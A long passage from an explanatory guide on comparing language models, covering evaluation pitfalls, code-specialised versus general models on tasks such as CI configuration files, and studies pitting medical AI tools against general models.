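In the invented example from the previous section, the general model wrote 66% of the firm's queries correctly and the code model 58%. Suppose the code model returns only the query, while the general model sometimes adds an explanation, and the firm's program tries to run the whole response. If this makes 15% of the general model's correct queries fail, its score drops to 56%, and the code model appears to be better. Someone who read a few of the failed responses would see the problem.

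For tasks whose answers a program can't check, researchers use another language model as a judge. Judges can favour longer answers, or answers that resemble their own writing. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts every right answer, but also accepts 20% of the first model's wrong answers and only 5% of the second's. The first will score 68% and the second 62%. The network's guide recommends comparing the judge's decisions with those of people on a representative sample. The researcher should do this separately for each model, because good overall agreement could hide this bias. The firm can avoid the problem by running each query and checking the rows it returns.

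The answer key may also be wrong. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the Princeton researchers found grading errors that made agents look overconfident when they had actually solved the task.

Two copies of a model may perform differently even with the same prompt and scorer. Many people run open models with compressed weights, which store each parameter less precisely and can lower the quality of the answers. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, but only about 35 at 4 bits. If a researcher compresses the large model to fit the available machine and runs the small one at full precision, the comparison will understate the benefit of size.

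A hosting company may also compress the weights, limit how much text a model can handle, or make a mistake in the chat template. The network's guide suggests checking early whether results roughly match the developer's published scores, and investigating if they are far apart.

There is some evidence of how much these choices matter together. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Among groups of results that should have been comparable and came from more than one organisation, 51.9% had scores that differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. This doesn't show which choices caused the differences, and such groups are unusual, since only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. But a lead of a few points between scores from two different sources is clearly weak evidence that one model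 is better.

### What a report must state

Readers can seldom trace such differences to their causes. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model and metric they examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) or the prompt template. A usable report of a comparison should state:

- The decision or causal question behind the comparison, and the ability that the test targets.
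- The source and number of the items, whether they were public before the models' training ended, and any check for contamination.
- The exact checkpoint or version of each model, the date of the run, the hosting provider and any compression of the weights.
- The full prompt and chat template for each model, along with any tools or web access.
- The temperature and other sampling settings, the reasoning effort and the output cap.
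- How many prompts and settings the researchers tried for each model, and on which items.
- The scoring code, the rule for extracting answers, and how many of each model's responses contained no answer that the program could find.
- The version and instructions of any judge model, and how often it agreed with people about each candidate's answers.
- The number of runs per item, the uncertainty of each score, and the results item by item, with the full responses if the researchers can release them.

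## Comparing code-specialised models with general ones

Code has strict syntax, so a model trained on a lot of it should make fewer mistakes with brackets, indentation and field names. That would help with database queries, settings files and other text that needs a fixed format. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common hypothesis that training on code also improves reasoning on tasks unrelated to programming, because code is logically consistent and less ambiguous than ordinary language.

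Code training could also do harm. A model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of code may lose some of its general knowledge. It may also apply patterns from the most common languages and formats where they don't belong.

Further training on code made Llama 2 better at coding but worse at mathematics. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens, of which 85% were code, 8% text about code and 7% ordinary text. They compared Code Llama with Llama 2 at the same sizes on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved.

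| Size | HumanEval: Llama 2 | HumanEval: Code Llama | GSM8K: Llama 2 | GSM8K: Code Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 12.2 | 33.5 | 14.7 | 13.0 |
| 13B | 20.1 | 36.0 | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| 34B | 22.6 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 32.7 |

These pairs are well matched because each Code Llama model started from the Llama 2 weights of the same size. Code Llama also had a short extra training stage on long texts, but at 34B this hardly changed the HumanEval score (48.2 without it, 48.8 with it). The code training more than doubled the 34B model's coding score but lowered its mathematics score by 9.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with a general improvement in reasoning.

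How much general ability a code model loses probably depends on how it was trained. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on coding tasks left scores for common sense and general knowledge essentially unchanged. Some later code models were also trained on more varied data. Qwen2.5-Coder's training data was 70% code, 20% ordinary text and 10% mathematics, according to *Quantize with Confidence* (2026), a study of compressed code models.

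### Doc2CI and its three matched pairs

Continuous integration (CI) services automatically build and test software whenever a programmer changes it. The programmer lists the steps in a configuration file, usually in YAML, a text format in which indentation and field names matter. These files look enough like code that a code model seems the obvious choice, although they aren't programs.

Ghaleb (2026), in *Doc2CI*, tested this on 3,363 pairs of a description and a matching configuration from the official documentation of GitHub Actions, CircleCI, GitLab CI and Travis CI. Sixteen models each wrote a configuration for every description, producing 53,808 files. Seven models were general and seven were code-specialised, all with open weights and 7 to 34 billion parameters. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Every model received the same prompt, which asked for a minimal valid configuration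 with no explanation. The open models ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits.

The main score measures how similar a model's file is to the one in the documentation. A small separate model turns the two files into lists of numbers, a and b, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical files score 1, and files with less in common score lower. Only the Qwen2.5 family had general and code versions of the same size and generation:

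| Size | General Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Code model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.609 | 0.600 | −0.009 |
| 14B | 0.612 | 0.639 | +0.027 |
| 32B | 0.636 | 0.638 | +0.002 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of items even a tiny difference can be significant. Ghaleb describes the effects as small and concludes that code training helps only the larger models.

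Another part of the study casts doubt on even that conclusion. For a fine-tuning experiment, Ghaleb reran two of the code models without extra training. The 7B model scored 0.575 instead of 0.600, and the 32B model 0.627 instead of 0.638. The second run left out 46 items that shared a description with another item. But even if the 7B model had scored 1 on all of them, leaving them out would have lowered its average only to about 0.594. Something else in the set-up must have changed, and it moved the scores by more than the gap between the paired models at either size. Ghaleb didn't rerun the general models, so their scores might have dropped just as much. The 14B result is the most convincing of the three, although its gap of 0.027 is barely larger than the 7B model's unexplained drop.

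The study's other two pairs favour the general model. Llama 3.1 8B beat CodeLlama-7B by 0.602 to 0.570, and Gemma 2 9B beat CodeGemma-7B by 0.586 to 0.571. But in both pairs the code model is smaller and from an earlier generation, so Ghaleb relies on the Qwen2.5 pairs for the controlled test. The averages for all seven models of each kind (0.605 for general, 0.591 for code) have the same weakness, and the gap is not statistically significant.

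Model size predicted quality somewhat better than specialisation did. Across the 14 open models, larger ones tended to score higher on three measures of how closely the text and structure matched the documentation (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.65). Size correlated less strongly with the main similarity score (0.47), and that correlation was not significant.

Ghaleb also had a sample of 385 files judged by hand, counting a file as usable if it would do the job with at most trivial edits. The usable share rose from 34.7% for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to 40.0% for those with 9 to 15 billion and 46.9% for larger models. Each group contributed only about 100 to 120 files, and the groups contain different model families, so the trend is suggestive at best. Ghaleb advises teams to prioritise model size over code specialisation. That seems reasonable for this task, although the Qwen2.5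 code model's similarity scores did not improve between 14 and 32 billion parameters.

### How the score changes the answer

Because a file can closely resemble the documentation and still not work, Ghaleb also checked each file against the service's schema, a formal description of the fields a configuration must or may contain. About 97% of the files were readable as YAML, but only 70.8% satisfied the schema.

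The two measures differ most strikingly for GPT-4o. On GitHub Actions it had the highest similarity of all 16 models (0.675), but only 17.2% of its files satisfied the schema. The prompt asked for a minimal configuration, and in 80% of cases GPT-4o returned a fragment that could not stand alone. Many of the documentation's examples are fragments too, so these answers scored well on similarity. GPT-4.1 nearly always wrote complete files, and 94.8% of them satisfied the schema. GPT-4o also wrote complete files for the other three services, and 84 to 92% were valid.

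In one case, the documentation's example was a single line that set permissions. GPT-4o reproduced the line and scored close to 1. Two CodeLlama models put the same setting inside a complete workflow and scored close to 0, although their files were valid YAML. A programmer who wants a line to paste into an existing file would prefer GPT-4o's answer, while someone without a file would need the complete workflow.

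Ghaleb examined 86 descriptions for which the best and worst models had very different similarity scores. In 51 of them, the main difference was that one model wrote a fragment and the other a complete file. The low-scoring model had clearly failed in only 18, for example by writing an explanation instead of a configuration.

Code models scored slightly lower than general models on similarity but higher on validity, with 73.8% of their files satisfying the schema against 65.0%. Part of that gap is due to one weak general model, Gemma 2 9B, which scored 43.6%. Without it, the general average would be about 68.6%. In the matched pair at 32 billion parameters, validity was almost equal, at 83.0% for the code model and 82.2% for the general one.

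Some of the failures look like habits that code training might create. Empty, repetitive or non-YAML answers made up 5.2% of the code models' sampled files and none of the general models'. Nearly all of these came from CodeLlama, which often began with an introductory sentence despite the instruction to output only the configuration. When the task was to specify the CircleCI version, CodeGemma-7B wrote a file in the syntax of GitHub Actions, the most common CI service in public code. Ghaleb reports this kind of mixing among the models generally, so it is weak evidence about the effect of code training.

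A simple repair step made far more difference than the choice between the two kinds of model. When a file failed the schema check, Ghaleb sent the error message back to the model for one correction, which raised the 32B code model's validity from 81.0% to 93.7%. Fine-tuning on the documentation raised similarity from 0.627 to 0.779 but lowered validity to 56.7%, because the model learned to write fragments like those in its training examples. The firm choosing a model for database queries could add a similar repair step, since a database also returns an error when a query is malformed.

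### The claim that code training helps with everything

Das and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion, crediting code training for gains of 4.8 to 11.7 points on five benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Their summary table confirms the size problem, because on all five benchmarks they compare CodeLlama-34B with Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, which are less than a quarter of its size.

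There is also good reason to doubt that CodeLlama-34B was ahead at all. The table lists absolute differences, which don't show which model scored higher. The scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* gives that leaderboard's scores for the much larger Code Llama 70B, and Hugging Face also lists scores for a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B:

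| Benchmark | Gap reported by Das and colleagues | Code Llama 70B | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 5.88 | 56.7 | 66.2 |
| HellaSwag | 7.49 | 78.2 | 85.0 |
| Winogrande | 4.81 | 75.2 | 77.9 |

The small Mistral model beats even the 70B code model on all three. If ordinary Mistral-7B scores anywhere near its fine-tuned version, CodeLlama-34B could lead it as claimed only by scoring far above the 70B version, which has twice as many parameters. Hugging Face also has a run of a copy of the 34B model that scored only 31.8 on HellaSwag, but that run may have gone wrong, since guessing would give about 25.

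The paper's text is also inconsistent about which models did better. Das and colleagues write that code models generally fail at mathematical reasoning, but also that CodeLlama-34B leads by 11.45 points on GSM8K. They say that CodeLlama-13B beat Vicuna-7B by 4.53 points on truthfulness, but recommend Vicuna-7B for work where truthfulness matters most. Most likely, the general models scored higher in these comparisons, and Das and colleagues misread the direction of the unsigned gaps.

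Even then, the results wouldn't show that code training does harm, because the general models also come from different families and generations. CodeLlama-34B more plausibly wins the study's test of explaining Python code, but its reported leads there are at most about 0.035 on scales from 0 to 1, and the difference in model size could explain those too.

### Experiments that vary the training data

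Waheed and colleagues avoided most of these confounds by training the models themselves. They took 14 models of up to 8 billion parameters from five families and trained three versions of each: one on 120,000 programming examples, one on 120,000 examples in ordinary language, and one on an equal mixture of the two. They then compared these versions with the original model.

A version trained on code or on the mixture came first on 64% of the language and general-knowledge tasks, 86% of the mathematics and code-understanding tasks, and every code-generation task. The 64% is no better than chance might produce, while the 86% is clearly higher. Two of the three newly trained versions had seen code. If the type of data made no difference, one of those two would come first about 67% of the time if the original model never won, or 50% of the time if it won as often as the others.

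The perfect record on code generation also calls for some caution, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the programming answers in the training data and graded the code-generation test. The team used it as the grader because the small models often failed to produce code that would run. But the code-trained models had learned from the grader's own answers, which may have raised their scores. The ordinary-language examples also came from a different collection, so the two sets of training data differed in more than whether they contained code.

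The team's further experiments show more about which features of code help. The researchers altered the programming examples in various ways and trained a separate model on each version. Changes to layout and structure, such as removing all the spaces, generally did more damage than changes to names or comments, especially for mathematics and coding. Pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps without exact syntax, often worked as well as real code for tasks other than code generation, and so did flowcharts. Plain-language lists of the same steps generally did worst. Explicit structure therefore seems to matter more than the programming language itself. Python often worked best for language tasks, and Java and Rust for mathematics, but these differences were smaller.

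*The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that models improved at general reasoning after training on a different type of data, built to teach them to reason like programs. Training Qwen3-4B on this data raised its average on six general-reasoning benchmarks from 58.9 to 61.6, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62.7. The same two steps raised the 8B model's average from 60.2 to 61.7 and then to 63.8, although its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell by about two points. These gains are measured against the same models before the training, so they combine the effects of the code-like material and of extra practice in reasoning. They are also weak evidence about ordinary code-specialised models, which mostly train on existing programs.

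### Code search

Specialised models have a clearer advantage in searching for code. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven embedding models, which work like the dense retrievers built from Qwen2.5-7B. Embedding models don't generate text, so these results can't show which model is better at writing code.

Older search benchmarks may overstate how well code models perform. Xue and colleagues found that more than 85% of one popular benchmark came from a dataset and its derivatives, and that several code models had used that dataset in training. To reduce this problem, they rewrote programming-contest problems with new names, stories and examples but kept the underlying tasks the same. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer of the rewritten problems than the originals in all five programming languages, which suggests that it had partly recognised the originals.

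The benchmark has three tasks: finding code that matches a description, finding the description that matches a piece of code, and finding equivalent code in another programming language. Scores are NDCG@10, the measure used earlier for the Qwen2.5 variants, and higher is better. The table shows eight of the eleven models.

| Model | Kind | Text to code | Code to text | Code to code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
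| Gemini Embedding 2 | Closed | 0.434 | 0.813 | 0.698 | 0.637 |
| C2LLM-7B | Code | 0.443 | 0.795 | 0.659 | 0.629 |
| C2LLM-0.5B | Code | 0.430 | 0.753 | 0.656 | 0.603 |
| Jina-code-0.5B | Code | 0.386 | 0.755 | 0.677 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | General | 0.390 | 0.728 | 0.392 | 0.546 |
| F2LLM-0.6B | Code | 0.344 | 0.665 | 0.334 | 0.491 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | General | 0.328 | 0.660 | 0.320 | 0.481 |
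| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | General | 0.349 | 0.617 | 0.384 | 0.477 |

C2LLM-0.5B beat the general Qwen3-Embedding-8B on every task, despite being one-sixteenth the size. The gap was widest for finding equivalent code, where C2LLM-0.5B scored about twice as high. Gemini Embedding 2 was best overall, but C2LLM-7B beat it at finding code from a description. Every model scored close to zero on short keyword queries, which Xue and colleagues consider the closest to what developers type.

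Xue and colleagues say that code-specialised models always beat general models of similar or larger size on code-heavy tasks, but their own results include an exception. F2LLM-0.6B, which they classify as code-specialised, did worse than the general Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B at finding code from either a description or other code. The models also differ in design and training data, so the benchmark is better evidence about which one to use than about the effect of code training. Zhang, Bi and Guo provide some of the missing causal evidence by comparing variants of Qwen2.5-7B, and they found that code training clearly improved code search.

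### When code specialisation helps

The evidence for code specialisation is strongest on tasks that deal with program code, particularly when the general model was trained on little code. Llama 2 was weak at programming, and training it on code improved it greatly. Newer general models such as Apertus often have much more code in their training data, so specialisation probably adds less.

Code training may also help a little with knowledge about programming. *CodeSimpleQA* (2025) tests models on factual questions about code, including general and code-specialised versions of Qwen2.5 at the same sizes. The code version scored 20.1 against the general version's 17.8 at 1.5 billion parameters, and 21.3 against 18.6 at 3 billion. But Qwen3-4B, a newer general model, scored 26.0, slightly more than the 25.2 of the older and larger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

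The matched pairs show no dependable advantage for either kind of model on configuration files. The case for a code model is weaker still for work that involves no code. Code Llama's performance in mathematics fell, and the experiments that found wider benefits used training data designed or selected for the purpose.

Database queries are code, so the firm has good reason to test a code model. It should also test the newest general models it can afford, using its own requests for all of them. If it can give each model one chance to correct a failed query, the test should include that step, since a model that writes slightly worse first drafts may be better at fixing them.

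## Comparing domain-tuned models with general ones

Developers specialise models for fields such as medicine, law and finance in three main ways: continued pretraining on the field's documents, supervised fine-tuning on example tasks with correct answers, and retrieval, which adds documents to the prompt without changing the model.

A comparison has to make clear whether it tests continued pretraining, retrieval or fine-tuning, because each would lead to a different decision. If continued pretraining explains the difference in performance, a hospital should look for a model that has had it. If retrieval does, the hospital could connect its own guidelines to the general model it already uses. Gains from fine-tuning may not extend beyond tasks similar to the training examples.

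Some products combine these methods. To separate medical training from retrieval, a researcher could test one general model in four versions:

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| General model | A | B |
| Same model after medical training | C | D |

A is the general model, B is the general model with retrieval, C is the medically tuned model, and D is the tuned model with retrieval. C − A is the effect of medical training alone, and B − A is the effect of retrieval alone. D − B shows whether the training still helps when the model has retrieval, which is what matters to a hospital that would use retrieval anyway. A researcher who compares only A and D can't tell whether the training or the retrieval produced the difference.

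### Medical models and their parents

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical language models with the exact open general models they were built from, such as Llama 2 or Mistral 7B. They did the same for two medical models that also accept images.

The team chose prompts separately for each model. They generated ten random prompt formats, added one written by hand, and combined each with ten sets of three solved examples, which gave 110 combinations. Each model then answered the test questions using the combination that had worked best for it on separate validation questions. If a medical model's developers recommended a particular format, the team kept it and varied only the examples. This may have slightly favoured the general parents, which had more combinations to choose from.

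The main measure was the difference in accuracy on the same n questions:

Δ = (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − gᵢ)

mᵢ is 1 if the medical model answered question i correctly and 0 if it didn't, and gᵢ is the same for its parent. Many medical test sets are small, so a difference can arise by chance. To allow for this, the team randomly resampled the test questions 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated Δ each time. If the middle 95% of these values included zero, they called the comparison a tie.

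*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to ten medical language models and added eight sets of questions about clinical notes. Some asked whether a patient's notes showed diabetes or asthma, and others what an abbreviation meant. The table shows the results with three solved examples in the prompt. Each case is one pair of models on one set of questions.

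| Questions | Medical model better | Tie | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (2024) | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes (2025) | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

If medical training made no difference anywhere, the medical model would look better by chance in about 2.5% of cases and worse in another 2.5%. It looked worse far more often than that, so the training often made the model worse. In the 2024 study, BioMistral-7B was the only medical language model that consistently beat its base model, and both scored fairly poorly.

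The clinical notes may have caused particular trouble because much of the medical training used journal articles. Notes contain more jargon and abbreviations than articles, and their grammar is often poor, so a model can train on a lot of medical text and still see little that resembles them.

Developers of medical models had usually reported better results for them, partly because they used weaker tests. Of the nine papers that introduced these models, six compared the new model with the one it was built from, and none checked whether the difference was statistically significant. In their own experiments, Jeong and colleagues found that medical training also looked more useful when they used one fixed prompt for every model and no significance test.

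However, the two models in some pairs differ in more than medical training, contrary to what Jeong and colleagues write. Their own list of training data shows that Clinical Camel was also trained on ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and that the developers of OpenBioLLM didn't disclose their data. Some of the models learned mainly from journal articles and others from sets of questions and answers, so the results also mix continued pretraining with fine-tuning. The results are good evidence about medical training as developers practised it in 2023 and 2024, but they can't show which method was at fault.

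### When domain training helps

When the team fine-tuned both models in each pair before testing them, similar to the train-before-test method described earlier, the medical language models beat their parent models by an average of 1.6% on medical knowledge questions. They showed no significant advantage on clinical notes, and the medical models that accept images gained little or nothing. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model for one task therefore has little to gain by starting from a medical one. Zhang, Bi and Guo similarly found that most differences between the Qwen2.5 variants on search disappeared after shared training.

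Domain training seems to have helped earlier models more. Jeong and colleagues cite BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, two models from 2019 that were better than general ones at tasks such as picking out medical concepts in patient reports. They also cite Xiao and colleagues (2021), who found a similar benefit for predicting court judgments. Jeong and colleagues suggest that newer general models already have a lot of medical knowledge and may even have been trained on the same articles. Apertus's ordinary instruction tuning, for example, included medical examples. If this explanation is right, domain training should help most with material that developers of general models can't get, such as a hospital's private records.

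Some newer specialised models score well, but their results don't isolate the effect of domain training. MedGemma-3-4B scored far higher than the general Gemma-3-1B in Wang and Heckel's diagnosis test, but it has about four times as many parameters. In finance, Polyglot-DC's lead over other open models of similar size may be due as much to distillation from a larger model as to the financial training.

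### The *Nature Medicine* study

Many doctors use clinical AI products whose makers don't disclose the underlying model. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. The study compared two such products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The general models outperformed the clinical products on medical benchmarks. The journal also released the study's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' objections and the team's replies.

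The study had three parts:

- **MedQA:** 500 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
- **HealthBench:** 500 realistic health questions. A panel of three AI models scored the answers against criteria based on doctors' opinions.
- **Real queries:** 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's own secure version of GPT. Twelve doctors rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors rated each answer.

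The team added Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above search results, to the third part. In the table, the doctors' ratings come from the peer-review file and the other scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

| System | MedQA | Correct out of 500 | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 487 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
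| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 471 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 451 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 448 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 442 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | – | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Claude answered three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence and nine more than UpToDate, differences that could easily be due to chance. Gemini answered 39 more correctly than OpenEvidence, but also 36 more than Claude. These results show that Gemini and GPT did well on the exam, but they are weak evidence about general models as a group.

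The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, but a reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had created both the benchmark and one of the tested models. The first version of the paper used a single OpenAI model to score the answers. The team replaced it with the three general models in the study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which then scored their own and each other's answers. The team acknowledged that this could still bias the scores and agreed to treat the doctors' ratings as the main evidence.

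In those ratings, all twelve doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools, and every statistically significant difference was between a general model and one of the other three systems. The doctors often gave the same answer different marks. Their agreement was only 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although 89 to 95% of their marks were within one point of each other. But each system's average draws on 300 ratings, so much of this disagreement should even out.

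OpenEvidence scored lowest for clarity, at 2.84, and the team concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. But the doctors' written comments on low-scoring answers suggest that the problem went beyond presentation. Of the 33 comments about missing safety-critical information, 12 concerned OpenEvidence, more than any other system. This evidence is weak, because comments were optional and the team sorted them afterwards. The systems didn't differ significantly in how often they produced harmful content or invented facts. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, while the general models refused 1 to 3%.

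The team also tested the two groups under different conditions. It sent questions to the general models through their programming interfaces (APIs), but typed them into the clinical tools' websites by hand because those tools had no public APIs. The general models had web search turned on, so they may have been able to look up answers to the public benchmarks.

The timing favoured the general models as well. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the journal version, the team replaced all three with newer models, run in February 2026, but kept the clinical tools' MedQA and HealthBench answers from autumn 2025. The general models were already ahead in the first version, so the delay can't explain the whole result. The delay also doesn't affect the results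 on real queries, because the team ran the clinical tools again for those.

### The companies' objections

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. One of its complaints was contamination, since MedQA and HealthBench are public and the general models may have trained on their questions. A reviewer had already raised this problem, and the team had added the real queries partly to address it. The general models also led on those queries, so contamination can't be the only reason for their success.

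The team published its scoring guide but only some examples of the real queries, and both companies objected. UpToDate called the sample "limited" and "non-reproducible". OpenEvidence called the data "contaminated", partly because the queries weren't public, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. But keeping questions private is a standard way to prevent contamination. The better objection is that outsiders can't check whether the queries were a fair sample.

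OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its API to build a competing product for their hospital, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, a co-author, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the journal and the team's institutions required. The allegation, even if true, wouldn't show that the scores are wrong, but it makes the choice of queries more important, because blinding the doctors couldn't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

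Two outside experts Spichak interviewed considered the real queries the most compelling part of the study. One of them, the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, also thought the doctors' overall ratings would favour general models because those models are more fluent and conversational.

The MedQA scores are out of date. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that by September 2026 OpenEvidence's new model, Darwin, had answered every MedQA question correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro already scores 97.4%, so the exam leaves little room to distinguish the best systems.

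### NOHARM

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about clinical tools. Its benchmark contains 100 cases based on real requests for advice from primary care doctors to specialists, plus 1,000 variants with some details changed. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much good or harm they would do.

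An AI grader matches each system's advice to these ratings. Precision, P, is the share of the recommended actions that the doctors considered appropriate. Recall, R, is the share of the appropriate actions that the system recommended. Both give more weight to actions with serious consequences, with severe harm counting 24 times as much as mild harm. The final score is:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A system therefore needs to both avoid bad advice and mention the important steps. The grader agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another.

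In the first version of the benchmark, the clinical tools had no clear lead. AMBOSS LiSA scored 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9%, according to ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions*. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases and LiSA made 11.9, as PPC Land reported.

The July 2026 revision covered more clinical tools and newer general models, and its result was much clearer. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, and as a group they beat the four best general models under every prompt. According to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), the tools were OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, Glass Health and AMBOSS's own LiSA, which scored 86.15%. LiSA's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, the lowest rate of any system. The highest was 24.6%, and doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

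Some of the clinical tools' advantage may come from their standing instructions. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt asking for complete advice, the general models improved but the clinical tools got worse. The team suspects the tools' makers had already tuned their instructions for medical advice. A hospital could also write better instructions for a general model, but the clinical tools stayed ahead even with the added prompt.

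The study also shows how easily fine-tuning can make a model appear medically skilled. As a check, the team fine-tuned MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, on the study's public cases. It then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main comparison showed this pattern.

Wu and colleagues also entered some of the cases into clinical products by hand, and these results were worse than the API results wherever they had both. The tests took place at slightly different times, so product updates may explain part of the gap. But the NYU team's *Nature Medicine* study used the clinical tools only through their websites, so it may have underestimated what they can do. For a doctor who would use the website anyway, the lower score is more relevant.

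NOHARM received money from Stanford, the US National Institutes of Health and other research funders. Some of its authors consult for Google DeepMind, which makes general models, so that connection gives them no obvious reason to favour the clinical tools.

### A study with OpenEvidence's own queries

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, also found in favour of a clinical tool. Their 620 questions came from doctors who used OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. A separate group of 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written each answer. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

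The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

The win difference runs from −100% to 100%, and ties count as neither wins nor losses. For accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7% (95% confidence interval 18.4% to 30.8%), compared with −1.5% for Claude, −2.1% for Gemini and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, completeness, source quality and how easily a doctor could verify the answer.

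Answer length explains some of these results. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. But OpenEvidence still had a win difference of 17.2% for accuracy when its answer was shorter.

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors who took part. Of the 12,000 doctors it emailed, 149 completed the evaluation, and about half of those already had accounts with the company. Account holders favoured OpenEvidence more strongly on accuracy (33.8%) than other doctors did (22.6%). None of the authors is affiliated with the company, and they fixed their analysis plan in advance. They also published the questions, answers and ratings, so others can check the calculations, but not how OpenEvidence drew the questions from its records.

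### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | *Nature Medicine* study, real queries | NOHARM, 2026 revision | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | NYU Langone's GPT tool | Stanford doctors' requests to specialists | OpenEvidence |
| Who judged the answers | 12 doctors, one answer at a time | AI grader using doctors' ratings | 149 doctors, comparing pairs |
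| Access to clinical tools | Website | API | API |
| Better results | General models | Clinical tools | OpenEvidence |

The NYU team found that general models were better on queries from a general chatbot, while Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence was better on queries from OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because doctors may use the two kinds of tool for different questions, and each company has probably improved its product for the questions it receives.

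Different questions can't fully explain the reversal, because both teams also used questions from HealthBench. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence scored more than 14 points below every general model on that benchmark. In the later study, doctors preferred its answers on HealthBench questions, with a win difference of 14.1% for accuracy. Newer general models can't explain it either, since they should have been harder for OpenEvidence to beat.

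OpenEvidence had probably changed a good deal between the studies. The NYU team collected its HealthBench answers in September 2025, while Feng and colleagues used the June 2026 version through the API. The NYU study used AI judges applying fixed criteria, whereas Feng and colleagues had doctors compare pairs of answers. However, when Feng and colleagues had AI models compare the same pairs, OpenEvidence generally ranked first again, so the use of AI judges alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

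### Products and the effect of domain training

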